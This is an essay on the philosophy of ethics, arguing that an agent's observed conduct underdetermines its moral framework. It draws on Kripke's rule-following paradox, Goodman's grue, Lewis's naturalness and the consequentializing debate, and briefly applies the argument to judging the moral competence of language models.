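# The underdetermination of moral frameworks by observed conduct

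## What is observed and what is inferred

People judge one another's values largely by their actions, and engineers now judge machines in much the same way. However, any record of what an agent did is compatible with several accounts of its values, some of which contradict each other. This problem is the underdetermination of moral frameworks by observed conduct. A *conduct record* is a finite list of situations in which someone observed the agent, with the options it had and the one it took. A *moral framework* is an account of which features of a choice matter morally and how they weigh against one another. A framework implies *verdicts*, which are judgements that a given option in a given situation is permissible or impermissible.

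Suppose an observer sits in on twenty consultations with a financial adviser, human or machine. In each one the adviser could tell the truth, lie or keep silent, and each time the adviser tells the truth, sometimes at the cost of a commission. The adviser may think lying is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences (an act-based framework). Or the adviser may have no objection to lying as such, but think it bad for people to have false beliefs, which lies tend to produce (an outcome-based framework). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* reasons that if false belief is bad in itself, then deception is bad as a means to it, and nobody ought to lie without a good reason, even where the lie causes no pain. Or the adviser may simply want to avoid disapproval, and people disapprove of liars (an approval-based framework). An observer who wants to predict what the adviser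 will do next has to consider this framework too, because it ranks the options even if avoiding disapproval may not deserve to be called a moral concern.

All three frameworks fit because, in all twenty consultations, a lie would have left the client with a false belief and would have drawn disapproval if discovered. Lying, causing a false belief and risking disapproval always went together in these consultations, but they could easily occur separately. If a swindler is about to mislead ten people and the adviser can stop him only by lying to him, the lie is still wrong under the act-based framework but probably right under the outcome-based one, since one false belief prevents ten. If nobody could ever trace a lie, the approval-based adviser would have no reason to be honest, while the other two would have all the reasons they had before. A *discriminating case* is a situation in which two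 frameworks that fit the record so far recommend different acts, and the observer's twenty consultations contain none.

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, whether of the act itself or of something related to it, such as a rule or a motive. The outcome-based adviser is a simple sort of consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes deontology, in its best-known forms, as the view that some choices are wrong however good their effects. The act-based adviser is a deontologist about lying. Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* summarizes contractualists as explaining right and wrong through ideas such as a hypothetical agreement or cooperation between rational agents. The approval-based adviser is not a contractualist, because what the people in the room will disapprove of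 can differ from what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Virtue ethics assesses what kind of person someone is and should be, so a virtue ethicist would ask whether the adviser is honest and would treat the twenty true statements as signs of honesty.

### From the act to the reason

Several inferences lie between the twenty acts and the adviser's values. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) provides a notation that helps to separate them. Let K be a situation and [K] the set of options available in it. A moral theory picks out a subset of these, R(K), the permissible options. R(K) may contain one option, several or all of them, or it may be empty, in which case the agent faces a moral dilemma. Formally, R is the same sort of object as the choice functions economists use to describe what people choose, but Dietrich and List use it to describe what people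 may permissibly choose. This difference is important here because the observer sees only a single option taken and wants to know the full set of permissible ones.

With three options, there are eight possible sets of permissible actions. If the observer assumes that the adviser only does what the adviser thinks permissible, the four sets without truth-telling are ruled out. Four remain: truth alone, truth or silence, truth or a lie, and all three. Lying is permissible in only two of these. Even with this generous assumption, the observer learns nothing about whether the adviser thinks lying is wrong from watching the adviser tell the truth. Over twenty consultations, 4²⁰ combinations remain possible, a little over a trillion.

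The generous assumption may also be false. People sometimes do things they believe to be wrong. An adviser who has promised confidentiality may blurt out a truth despite judging it impermissible to do so. Other advisers tell the truth from habit, or because they are bad at lying, without judging whether it is permissible. Some acts also go beyond duty. Dietrich and List mention theories that distinguish, among the permissible options, those that a saint or a hero would choose. An adviser who gives up a large commission to volunteer an unwelcome truth may think that silence would have been acceptable. Observers are apt to infer that the adviser considers disclosure a duty, when it is only a high personal standard.

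How much an act reveals depends on the framework behind it. Critics of consequentialism complain that it makes every act either required or forbidden. If an adviser holds such a framework and lives up to it, R(K) has one member unless options tie, and the observer can infer the verdict from the act. Deontologists typically recognise wide permissions to do less than the best, so a deontologist's act reveals less. The observer therefore needs to know roughly what kind of framework the adviser holds before inferring verdicts from acts, but the framework is what the observer is trying to find out.

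Suppose that the observer gets past this and somehow has the adviser's verdicts on all twenty situations. The *deontic content* of a framework is much larger: it is the whole body of verdicts, across every situation that could arise. To get from twenty verdicts to the deontic content, the observer has to extrapolate, and the twenty verdicts are compatible with many extrapolations. (Saul Kripke's argument about rule-following, that nothing in a person's past answers fixes which rule they were following, is the most radical version of this worry.)

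A framework includes reasons as well as its full deontic content. In Dietrich and List's representation, a theory's reasons specify which properties matter in each situation and rank sets of those properties. The property that matters for the act-based adviser is whether a statement would be a lie, and for the outcome-based adviser it is how many false beliefs would result. Frameworks with different specifications can yield exactly the same R, which philosophers call *extensional equivalence*. For example, an adviser who looks only at outcomes but counts "that I lie now" as a worse outcome than any other will rule out exactly the lies that an absolute prohibition rules out, but for a different reason.

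### Two kinds of underdetermination

Observed conduct can underdetermine moral frameworks in two ways, which call for different remedies. In *finite-record underdetermination*, several frameworks fit all the observed cases but disagree about at least one unobserved case. In *complete-record underdetermination*, several frameworks give the same verdict in every possible case and differ only in how they explain the verdicts.

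The remedy for the finite-record problem is to observe more cases, preferably ones that distinguish between frameworks. Economists have tried this with people, in experiments similar to the adviser example. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Typically, a participant privately sees a random outcome, such as a die roll, reports it, and receives money in proportion to the number reported. The experimenter can't tell whether an individual lied, but knows how the reports of an honest group would look. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues found eleven models of motivation that matched all the main regularities in this record of conduct.

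They then designed four new tests with more than 1,600 participants. In one, participants drew from an urn, and the experimenters raised the share of high-paying draws from 10 to 60 percent. If only a dislike of lying held people back, this change should have made no difference, since a lie about a given draw is the same lie either way. But the share of people who lied upwards rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because a high report now looked less suspicious. This result ruled out models in which a dislike of lying is the only restraint. The pooled data had already ruled out models in which people care only about their reputation for truthful reporting, because those models predict that people will often converge on a single report, and they never did. In the two models that remained, people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

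This result gives some reason to hope that new cases will help distinguish between moral frameworks, and also reason not to assume that an adviser must hold just one of the three. But it describes groups, so it doesn't show what motivated any particular participant. Abeler and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared the remaining models only with the others they considered.

No test of this kind can help with complete-record underdetermination, because no case would distinguish the frameworks. The observer needs other evidence, such as what the adviser says about its reasons, how it works internally or how it came to be as it is. Alternatively, the observer can decide that the remaining difference is unimportant. Dietrich and List report that the philosopher Jamie Dreier holds roughly this view and thinks little is at stake between theories with the same verdicts. They reply that anyone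 who thinks moral reasons matter should disagree. Dreier's view seems right for someone who only wants to predict the adviser's verdicts, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the adviser cares about clients.

Even a complete record of an adviser's acts may not show all of the adviser's moral verdicts. Suppose an observer knew that the adviser would tell the truth in every possible situation. The observer still wouldn't know whether the adviser thinks all lies are wrong, because the adviser might think some lies permissible and never care to tell one. The observer might learn more by watching the adviser judge other people's lies, but not by watching the adviser tell the truth more often.

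### The parallel with science

Philosophers of science have worked on similar problems for over a century. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with many background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what. In 1951 W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all human knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates this "holist" problem from a "contrastive" one, in which the same evidence supports more than one theory. The contrastive problem arises with a finite record because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many more. It can also arise with a complete record. Newton's mechanics yields the same predictions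 whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moves at a constant velocity, so no observation could favour one over the other. The holist problem arises in the adviser example too. If the adviser says something false, the observer can give up the act-based framework, or keep it and suppose that the adviser had the facts wrong. Astronomers protected Newton's theory in this way when they posited an unseen planet to explain the orbit of Uranus, and they found Neptune. They later tried to explain Mercury's orbit by positing another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist.

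Baumann carries the analogy over to ethics and credits Dietrich and List with the first explicit mention of it. He asks which moral theory is correct, and his evidence is considered judgements about particular cases, which are already verdicts. The observer instead asks which framework this adviser acts on, and starts from acts alone, without verdicts on them. The observer can pursue this question without settling whether any moral theory is correct, since someone who thinks that none is can still believe that there is a fact about what moves the adviser.

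Two theories can entail the same data without being equally well supported by them. The opening chapter of Baumann's *Underdetermination in Science* takes this distinction from the philosopher Larry Laudan, and it helps to avoid exaggerating underdetermination. A creationist can claim that God made the earth in 4004 BCE and planted the fossils to deceive us. This claim entails the same fossils as standard geology, but hardly any scientist regards it as equally well supported. Similarly, "tell the truth to the first twenty clients and lie to everyone after that" fits the adviser's record, as do most of the trillion combinations above, but an observer may reasonably ignore nearly all of them. The act-based, outcome-based and approval-based frameworks are harder to dismiss, because each describes a motive that people recognise in themselves and others.

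### Who needs the inference

Anyone who must predict an agent's behavior, trust it or delegate to it, and who knows its values only from its conduct, has to make some part of this inference. How much they must infer depends on what they want from the agent. A twenty-first client with an ordinary question can rely on the record almost as it stands. An employer who wants to put the adviser in charge of a new line of business needs to know how the adviser would judge situations that nobody has seen them face. If the adviser will work where nobody can check, the employer has particular reason to rule out the approval-based framework, since an adviser with that framework stayed honest because they expected dishonesty to be found out.

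*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, notes that large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) are increasingly used as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions themselves. It warns that existing evaluations may not assess the moral reasoning these roles require. Researchers distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' term "facsimile problem" for the danger that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. A University of Alabama at Birmingham article on a related paper in *Nature* gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision where people would want to know beforehand whether a model has moral competence or only imitates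 it.

With a machine, there is also the prior question of whether it has anything like a moral framework to find. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes a minimal test, which is whether a model that treats violation A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, also treats A as worse than C. Failing this test of transitivity rules out an ordering of values behind the model's choices, while passing makes one possible but does not prove it. The test is sensible, but a model that failed it might still be following a moral framework of another kind, since Dietrich and List deliberately allow the ranking inside a moral theory to be incomplete or even intransitive.

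## How a finite record leaves the next case open

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument about rule-following that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he presented the argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it. His example is addition, where one would expect very little doubt about which rule someone is following.

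Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so for each person there are numbers too large to have come up. Suppose that for one person every number so far has been smaller than 57. Somebody now asks for 68 + 57, and the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person used to mean something else by "plus", a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

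Every sum the person has done comes out the same under plus and quus. The sceptic says that if the person wants to go on using the word "plus" as before, the answer should be 5. Kripke calls this suggestion "absolutely wild", but it is logically possible, so if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. Remembering past answers doesn't help, because the sceptic agrees about all of them. Doing the sum doesn't help either, because the sceptic can always redefine quus to depart from addition at some larger number.

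In a moral version, suppose the largest account in the adviser's twenty consultations was worth $2 million. An honest adviser tells every client the truth, while a *quonest* adviser tells the truth to clients with up to $2 million and lies to anyone richer. The twenty consultations fit both, but the two advisers would treat a client with $3 million differently. Seeing the adviser tell that client the truth would only raise the threshold to $3 million, because any finite record has a largest account.

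Quonesty is more plausible than quaddition, because many people have known someone who was honest until enough money was involved, and nobody has met a quadder. Such a person may value honesty and money in an ordinary way, with the money mattering more to them above a certain sum, and need not follow a strange rule with a threshold in it. So an observer of the adviser has a practical reason to worry about quonesty, while a teacher of arithmetic has no such reason to worry about quus.

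Nelson Goodman had already raised a similar problem about induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is *grue* if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The same form of inference from the same evidence yields both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for any emerald first examined after t.

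Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as defective just because its definition mentions a time. He swapped the colours to define a companion word, *bleen*, which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green", since a green thing is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so the form of the definitions can't show which one to use for predictions. "Tell the truth to the first twenty clients and lie to everyone after that" is a rule of the same kind. Kripke compared Wittgenstein's problem with the work of Goodman, Quine and Hume. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* calls it strange that he also described the problem as the most radical and original in the history of scepticism.

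### Counting the patterns that still fit

A record can leave many patterns of conduct open, even in a simple case. Suppose that only five yes-or-no features of a consultation could affect whether the adviser tells the truth: whether a commission is at stake, whether the truth is unwelcome, whether the client is a novice, whether a colleague is listening, and whether anyone is taking notes. These combine into 2⁵ = 32 kinds of situation. A complete pattern of conduct specifies whether the adviser tells the truth in each kind, so there are 2³² possible patterns, or about 4.3 billion.

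Now suppose that the twenty consultations were all of different kinds. The observer can discard every pattern that disagrees with any of them, which leaves about one in a million. But 12 kinds remain unobserved, and each could go either way, so 2¹² = 4,096 complete patterns still fit.

For each of the twelve unobserved kinds of case, the adviser tells the truth in 2,048 of the surviving patterns and doesn't in the other 2,048. An observer who started out treating all patterns as equally likely would therefore give even odds that the adviser tells the truth in the next new kind of case, despite having seen the adviser tell the truth in all twenty observed kinds. Even after the adviser had told the truth in thirty-one kinds, the odds on the last one would still be even. To learn anything about new kinds of case from old ones, an observer has to consider some patterns more likely than others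 before seeing the record.

The count depends on several assumptions, some of them generous. The adviser must act the same way in every situation of the same kind and never slip, and the observer must have the right list of features. If account size also matters, there are 64 kinds of situation. The twenty consultations cover at most twenty of them, and the remaining kinds, at least 44, leave at least 2⁴⁴ possible patterns, more than 17 trillion.

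The five features above were also convenient because they could vary from one consultation to the next. Whether a lie would mislead the client, and whether anyone could discover it, never varied in the adviser's record. If the list of five includes those two features, the record can cover at most 2³ = 8 kinds, however many consultations the observer sees. The remaining 24 kinds leave nearly 17 million patterns open, so an observer learns much more from a few varied consultations than from many similar ones.

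In another respect the count overstates the difficulty, because it treats the answer for each kind as independent of the others. About 85 percent of the 4,096 patterns depart from truth-telling in between four and eight of the twelve unobserved kinds, and usually the exceptions have nothing in common. In one such pattern, the adviser lies to a novice about welcome news when a colleague is listening, tells the truth if the colleague leaves, and lies again if somebody starts taking notes. No recognisable motive would produce this. But the twenty consultations fit this pattern as well as they fit honesty, so an observer who dismisses it is relying on knowledge of people in general.

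But some of the surviving patterns are not absurd. Each feature is present in 16 of the 32 kinds of case, and only 12 kinds are unobserved, so the record rules out an adviser who lies to every novice. It might not rule out one who lies to novices only when nobody is taking notes. This familiar form of dishonesty involves lying in only eight kinds of case, all of which could be among the unobserved 12. Dismissing absurd patterns shortens the list enormously but leaves some that a client would most want to exclude.

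### What the evidence settles and what the facts settle

These examples support the epistemic claim that the evidence does not settle which rule an agent is following. Kripke's sceptic makes the stronger claim that no fact about the agent settles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains how the sceptic moves from the first claim to the second. The sceptic grants the agent a faultless memory and perfect access to every fact about their own mind and behavior, then asks which of these facts makes it true that they meant plus. If the agent can't identify one even under these conditions, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one.

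Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, describes the procedure as an argument by elimination. Kripke goes through the facts about how the person has used the word, how they are disposed to use it and what they experienced while using it, and finds each insufficient. If nothing else is available, nobody means anything by any word. Kripke himself called this result "insane and intolerable". Some philosophers doubt this reading, including Hannah Ginsborg, who takes the sceptic's challenge to be about knowledge.

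If the stronger argument works for words, it probably works for values too. Boghossian maintains that it must extend beyond language, because thoughts and intentions also have contents, and the sceptic can ask what fixes those. As with the word "plus", there would be no fact about whether an adviser had intended honesty or quonesty, so an observer would have nothing to find out.

Conduct would still underdetermine the adviser's rule, and the count above would still hold, if Kripke's sceptic were completely wrong about meaning. Suppose the adviser has written out a complete rule with a perfectly determinate meaning and locked it in a safe. There is then a fact about which rule the adviser follows, but an observer who has seen only the twenty consultations still can't tell whether it is honesty or quonesty.

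A successful reply to the sceptic may not help the observer, because the reply has to identify a fact that makes one rule the right one, while the observer needs a reason to expect one continuation of the record over the others.

### Dispositions

The missing fact could be what the person would do if asked. Someone who means plus is disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, even if the question never comes up, and a quadder is disposed to answer 5.

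Kripke has three objections to the view that dispositions fix what a person means. First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so nobody is disposed to give their sum, and the sceptic can redefine quus to depart from addition only there. Second, dispositions include errors. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman named Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, then 28 is the right answer for whatever function she means, and she has never made a mistake. Third, as Boghossian puts it, a disposition to use a word in some way implies at most that one will, not that one should.

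Simon Blackburn tries to repair the theory by pointing out that a glass is fragile even in places it could never reach. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay on the way there. In the same sense, perhaps a person would give the right sum for numbers too long to read. Boghossian later replied that the glass would not have to change in order to break there, whereas the person would need a brain perhaps the size of the universe. A brain like that would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she has the potential to beat him now.

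Jared Warren tries to rule out errors by counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the person is not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who reliably gives the sum might mean addition and be answering correctly, or mean some other function and be answering incorrectly. To exclude the second possibility, Warren would have to define normal conditions as ones in which the person means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

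The objection from finitude is weaker for moral frameworks than for arithmetic, and the objection from error is stronger. Nobody can have a disposition for each of infinitely many sums, but an adviser could easily have one for each of 32 kinds of situation. But suppose the adviser would lie if frightened of losing the job. The adviser's framework may permit lying under that sort of threat, or it may forbid lying and the adviser would fail to follow it. The disposition is the same either way, and fear is common enough at work that one can't simply call the conditions abnormal.

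Dispositions are thus a partial and disputed answer to Kripke's stronger claim. They don't answer the epistemic claim, because the observer has seen only twenty of the adviser's acts, not the adviser's dispositions. Inferring from those acts what the adviser would do in the other twelve kinds of situation is the original problem again.

### The agent's own statement

The adviser could state the rule: "I never lie to clients." Kripke considers the equivalent reply for arithmetic, that the person learned a general instruction for adding and carries it in memory "as on a slate". The sceptic answers that the instruction is also made of words. If "plus" might have meant quus, then "count" or "never" might have had some equally deviant meaning, and a further instruction for interpreting the first would raise the same question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes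 Wittgenstein's own statement of the paradox: "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

The rule "I never lie to clients" doesn't specify whether a lie includes a misleading silence, an optimistic forecast, or a true statement chosen because the client will misunderstand it. Two advisers could sincerely state this rule and behave differently in each of these cases. Writing the rule into a machine wouldn't avoid the problem. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, treat moral rules as linguistic entities that can be encoded in a computer, and whoever encodes this one has to decide what counts as a lie.

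John McDowell thinks the regress begins with the mistaken assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. On his view, a trained person just applies the rule. If he is right, the sceptic's demand was confused and the stronger claim fails because of what understanding is, whether or not the speaker has stated a rule. A stated rule is more useful against the epistemic claim, because it is new evidence. Between people who share a language, it makes quonesty much less likely, provided that the speaker is sincere and knows their own mind. How far an observer can rely on the speaker's sincerity and self-knowledge is a question about stated reasons in general.

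### Community practice

Kripke, answering the paradox on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic wants. He says instead that people are entitled to say someone means addition if that person's answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if the wrong answers look like ordinary slips and not like "5". In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, speakers can judge that a woman means green by "green" once they have seen that her use of the word agrees with theirs.

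Whether a community can do even this much is controversial. If no fact about one person fixes what "plus" means, it is unclear how adding more people in the same position would produce such a fact. Crispin Wright (1984) allows that communal practice can support a thinner notion of correct usage, but he thinks that the community "ultimately fares no better" than a lone speaker at establishing objective meaning.

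Agreement is an even weaker test in ethics. The quonest adviser agrees with honest people in every case anyone has seen, so the community would be entitled to call the adviser honest, but it would be wrong about the client with $3 million. People also agree less about ethics. Everybody gives the same answer to 68 + 57, but equally well brought up people disagree about whether to lie to stop a swindler. Community practice explains why ordinary talk of honesty is legitimate, but it doesn't answer either claim. Kripke's version grants the stronger claim, and according to the epistemic claim, evidence such as agreement in past cases is insufficient.

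### Natural properties

David Lewis looked for the answer outside the agent. He called some properties more *natural* than others because they group things in ways that better match real similarities. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argues that more natural properties are more eligible to be what people mean or want. Green is more natural than grue. Adding is not perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since a quadder does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Nothing in an ordinary person amounts to an intention to switch, so the person means plus.

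Lewis thought that something like this was necessary because fit with behavior leaves far too much open, even if one knows everything the agent would do. An interpretation of an agent here is a pair of functions, C and V. C gives the probability the agent assigns to each way the world might be, and V measures how desirable each would be. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the agent receives, the act that follows has at least as high an expected value as any alternative. Lewis observes that if the agent receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in two worlds, one can swap those worlds' values of C and V without affecting the fit.

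The adviser's conduct can also fit a perverse interpretation. Suppose that after a truthful consultation the client either prospers or is ruined, and the adviser never finds out which. We might sensibly interpret the adviser as giving prosperity a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and ruin a probability of 0.1 and a value of −10. The expected value of the consultation is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If we swap the two pairs of numbers, the adviser expects ruin with probability 0.9 and values it at 10, while prosperity has a probability of 0.1 and a value of −10. The expected value is still 8, so the adviser behaves in exactly the same way. No consultation, real or imagined, could show whether the adviser wants clients to prosper or to be ruined.

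To exclude such readings, Lewis adds principles of charity, which favour attributing beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life. For example, an interpreter should presume that people want a long life, rather than that they want one only if they were not born on a Monday. Lewis holds that these presumptions can be overridden, and that stating them requires a distinction between natural and unnatural properties.

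If Lewis is right, he has answered the stronger claim, because the naturalness of adding is a fact that favours plus. But there are serious objections. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Critics also object that people usually know what they mean without inferring it, which would be surprising if what they meant depended on the structure of the world. James Shaw tries to keep Lewis's insight with less metaphysics. He holds that people mean addition because it is, in the everyday sense, the most regular and uniform way of continuing their clearly good answers.

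Unlike dispositions and community practice, Lewis's proposal also helps the observer predict the next case. An observer who assumes that agents usually have natural values can discard most of the 4,096 patterns and make a reasonable guess. But the assumption can be false of a particular adviser. It is also hard to apply to quonesty, which looks disjunctive as a rule about lying but may come from a single preference for large sums of money. And it does little to distinguish the act-based, outcome-based and approval-based frameworks, which are all reasonably natural.

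## How one framework can reproduce another's verdicts

Given enough cases, an observer could rule out quonesty and everything like it, but not frameworks that agree about every possible case. Philosophers have found ways to make serious moral theories match this exactly. *Consequentializing* a moral theory means building a consequentialist theory that reproduces its verdicts. Jamie Dreier described a simple method in 1993, and Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be consequentialized.

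Consequentialism here means act-consequentialism, which holds that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. This principle does not specify how to rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* points out that Bentham's utilitarianism and egoism share the principle, though Bentham's utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus pain and egoism ranks them by how good they are for the agent. A consequentializer keeps the principle and looks for a ranking that yields the same verdicts as some other theory.

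### Counting the act among its consequences

Suppose the adviser could tell a lie that would please the client and hurt nobody. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain will approve, while an act-based adviser will refuse. To copy the refusal, the consequentializer has to count the lie itself as part of the outcome.

Baumann recounts an early attempt in *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of his 2025 book *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*. Oldenquist proposed in 1966 that lying is a consequence of speaking in a certain way, and that speaking is a consequence of intentions and bodily movements. Atwell objected that this misdescribes actions, because writing answers on cards and looking at them during an exam may amount to cheating, but the cheating is not a further event that follows from them.

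Consequentializers now usually define an act's outcome as everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. If the adviser lies, the outcome includes the fact that the adviser has lied. Dreier calls this a *constitutive* consequence, as opposed to a causal one. His example is a badminton player practising her serve. Practice makes her fitter, but she may also value having badminton in her life, and practising is itself part of such a life.

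With outcomes defined so broadly, anything a deontologist thinks makes an act wrong can count as something that makes its outcome worse. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) translates an absolute ban on lying into roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. To reproduce the ban, the claim must be about her own lies rather than lies in general.

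### Ranking outcomes relative to the agent

Baumann gives an example with two people, here named Paula and Robert. Paula has made a promise. If she breaks it, Robert will be able to keep two promises of his own, and if she keeps it, he will have to break both. Many deontologists think that Paula must keep her promise anyway. But if every broken promise is equally bad, one broken promise is less bad than two, so a consequentialist has to tell her to break hers.

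Giving Paula's promise more weight doesn't solve the problem. Let *p* be the badness of Paula breaking a promise and *r* the badness of Robert breaking one. The outcome in which Paula keeps her promise ranks higher only if *p* > 2*r*. If the roles are reversed, so that Robert can keep one promise only if Paula breaks two, the deontologist says that Robert must keep his, which requires *r* > 2*p*. Together these give *p* > 2*r* > 4*p*, which is impossible if breaking promises is bad at all, so no single ranking of outcomes can give both verdicts.

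Consequentializers therefore give each agent a separate ranking. For example, a broken promise might count −3 in the ranking of the person who breaks it and −1 in everyone else's.

| Ranking | Paula keeps one, Robert breaks two | Paula breaks one, Robert keeps two |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −2 | −1 |
| Paula's | −2 | −3 |
| Robert's | −6 | −1 |

Paula ought to do what is best in her own ranking, so she keeps her promise. Her breaking it is better in Robert's ranking, but his ranking applies only to his own choices. When the roles are reversed, he must keep his promise for the same reason. The outcome in which Paula keeps her promise is better *relative to* her, meaning that it ranks higher from her position. This doesn't make it better *for* her, since she may lose a great deal by keeping her word.

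The weight of 3 is only an illustration. If four of Robert's promises were at stake, Paula's ranking would put breaking her own promise (−3) above letting his four be broken (−4). This reproduces the verdict of a moderate deontologist, who thinks that one may break a promise when enough depends on it. To reproduce an absolutist's verdicts, Paula's promise would need a weight that no number of other people's promises could exceed.

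Paula might also be able to break one promise today to avoid breaking two next week. All three promises are her own, so breaking one counts −3, breaking two counts −6, and by her ranking she should break today's. Deontologists usually think she should keep it. Jennie Louise and others respond by making the ranking relative to the time as well as to the agent. If a promise that Paula breaks now counts −7 and one that she breaks later still counts −3, keeping today's promise ranks higher, at −6 against −7. When next week comes, breaking either of that week's promises will count −7. This is why the adviser who looked only at outcomes, but matched an absolute ban on lying, had to count "that I lie now" as the worst outcome. Without "I", the adviser would lie to prevent other people's lies, and without "now", the adviser would lie to prevent their own later lies.

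Deontologists also permit people to do less than the best, so a single ranking for each person and time may still be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory with two rankings, on which an act is wrong only if some alternative scores higher on both. One ranking counts everyone's welfare except the agent's, and the other counts everyone's but multiplies the agent's by ten. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers in similar pain need only one each. If relief for one person counts as 1, giving the pills away scores 2 on both rankings, and keeping them scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. Neither option scores higher on both, so you may do either. The multiplier of ten is arbitrary, as the encyclopedia notes, but the example shows how consequentialists can allow both selfishness and generosity.

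The most general method, the *Footian Procedure*, ranks the outcome of each act the original theory permits above the outcomes of its impermissible alternatives, without using weights. This ranking reproduces the theory's verdicts exactly, provided that they have a structure a ranking can represent.

This limits what an observer can learn from a discriminating case. If the adviser refuses to lie to the swindler who is about to mislead ten people, the observer can discard the simple outcome-based framework, which counts false beliefs and prefers one false belief to ten. But a consequentialist who ranks "that I lie now" as worse than ten false beliefs would also refuse, so the refusal rules out one consequentialist framework but not consequentialism. Campbell Brown has remarked that arguing with act-consequentialists can be frustrating because any counterexample presupposes a ranking they are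 free to reject. The ranking plays the role of the background assumption in Duhem's problem.

### Deontologizing

The copying also works in the other direction. Benjamin Sachs suggests listing every verdict of a consequentialist theory as a commandment. If the theory implies that killing Jones is impermissible, "DON'T kill Jones" goes on the list. Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar construction as a shopping list, and it does look little like a moral theory. Principles normally apply to more than one situation and don't name particular people. One could replace Jones's name with a description so detailed that it fits only him, but this would meet the requirement without serving its purpose.

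Baumann tries to do better with tools that deontologists already use. If a consequentialist theory never permits torture for its own sake, a single prohibition can replace thousands of entries on the list. A single prohibition won't work for lying, which most consequentialists think is sometimes right, but W. D. Ross's idea of a *prima facie* duty helps. Such a duty settles what to do if nothing else is at stake. Otherwise it has to be weighed against other duties, but it doesn't disappear when they outweigh it. So a deontologist can recognise a duty not to lie and a duty to prevent deception, and say that the second outweighs the first exactly when a lie would reduce the number of false beliefs. This deontologist would lie to the swindler, just as the simple outcome-based adviser would.

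The doctrine of double effect, another possible tool, permits some harms that an agent foresees but does not intend, such as one death that results from saving five people. It is less useful in the swindler case, because the adviser saves the ten people by deceiving the swindler and so has to intend the deception.

In *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, Paul Hurley instead proposes ranking acts directly, by the reasons for and against them, and holding that people ought to perform the best act. To copy a consequentialist theory, one ranks acts in the same order as the theory ranks their outcomes. Baumann doubts that many deontologists would recognise the result as deontological, since they tend to think that duties don't depend on any ranking. Hurley could reply that consequentializers also stretch their tradition when they give each agent a separate ranking.

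A list of duties that matches the verdicts still lacks an explanation of what makes acts right. Portmore offers a recipe for supplying one, which he calls *Kantianizing*. Kantians hold that an act is permissible if and only if it treats humanity as an end in itself and never merely as a means. To Kantianize utilitarianism, one claims that people treat humanity as an end if and only if they give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximizing total utility. The Kantianized theory requires the same acts as utilitarianism, but on the ground that they respect humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes the recipe. If acts are right because they are F on one theory, and because they are G on another, proponents of the first can reproduce the second's verdicts by assuming that an act is F if and only if it is G.

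Portmore thinks that almost any principle could serve as F. Baumann disagrees, citing a theory on which acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people. If the theory specifies who these people are, it can't match utilitarianism, which would sometimes require them to suffer for the greater benefit of others. The recipe works only with a principle vague enough to fit the borrowed verdicts, such as "treat humanity as an end". That vagueness makes it hard to predict an adviser's conduct from a professed respect for clients.

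### Parfit's convergence argument

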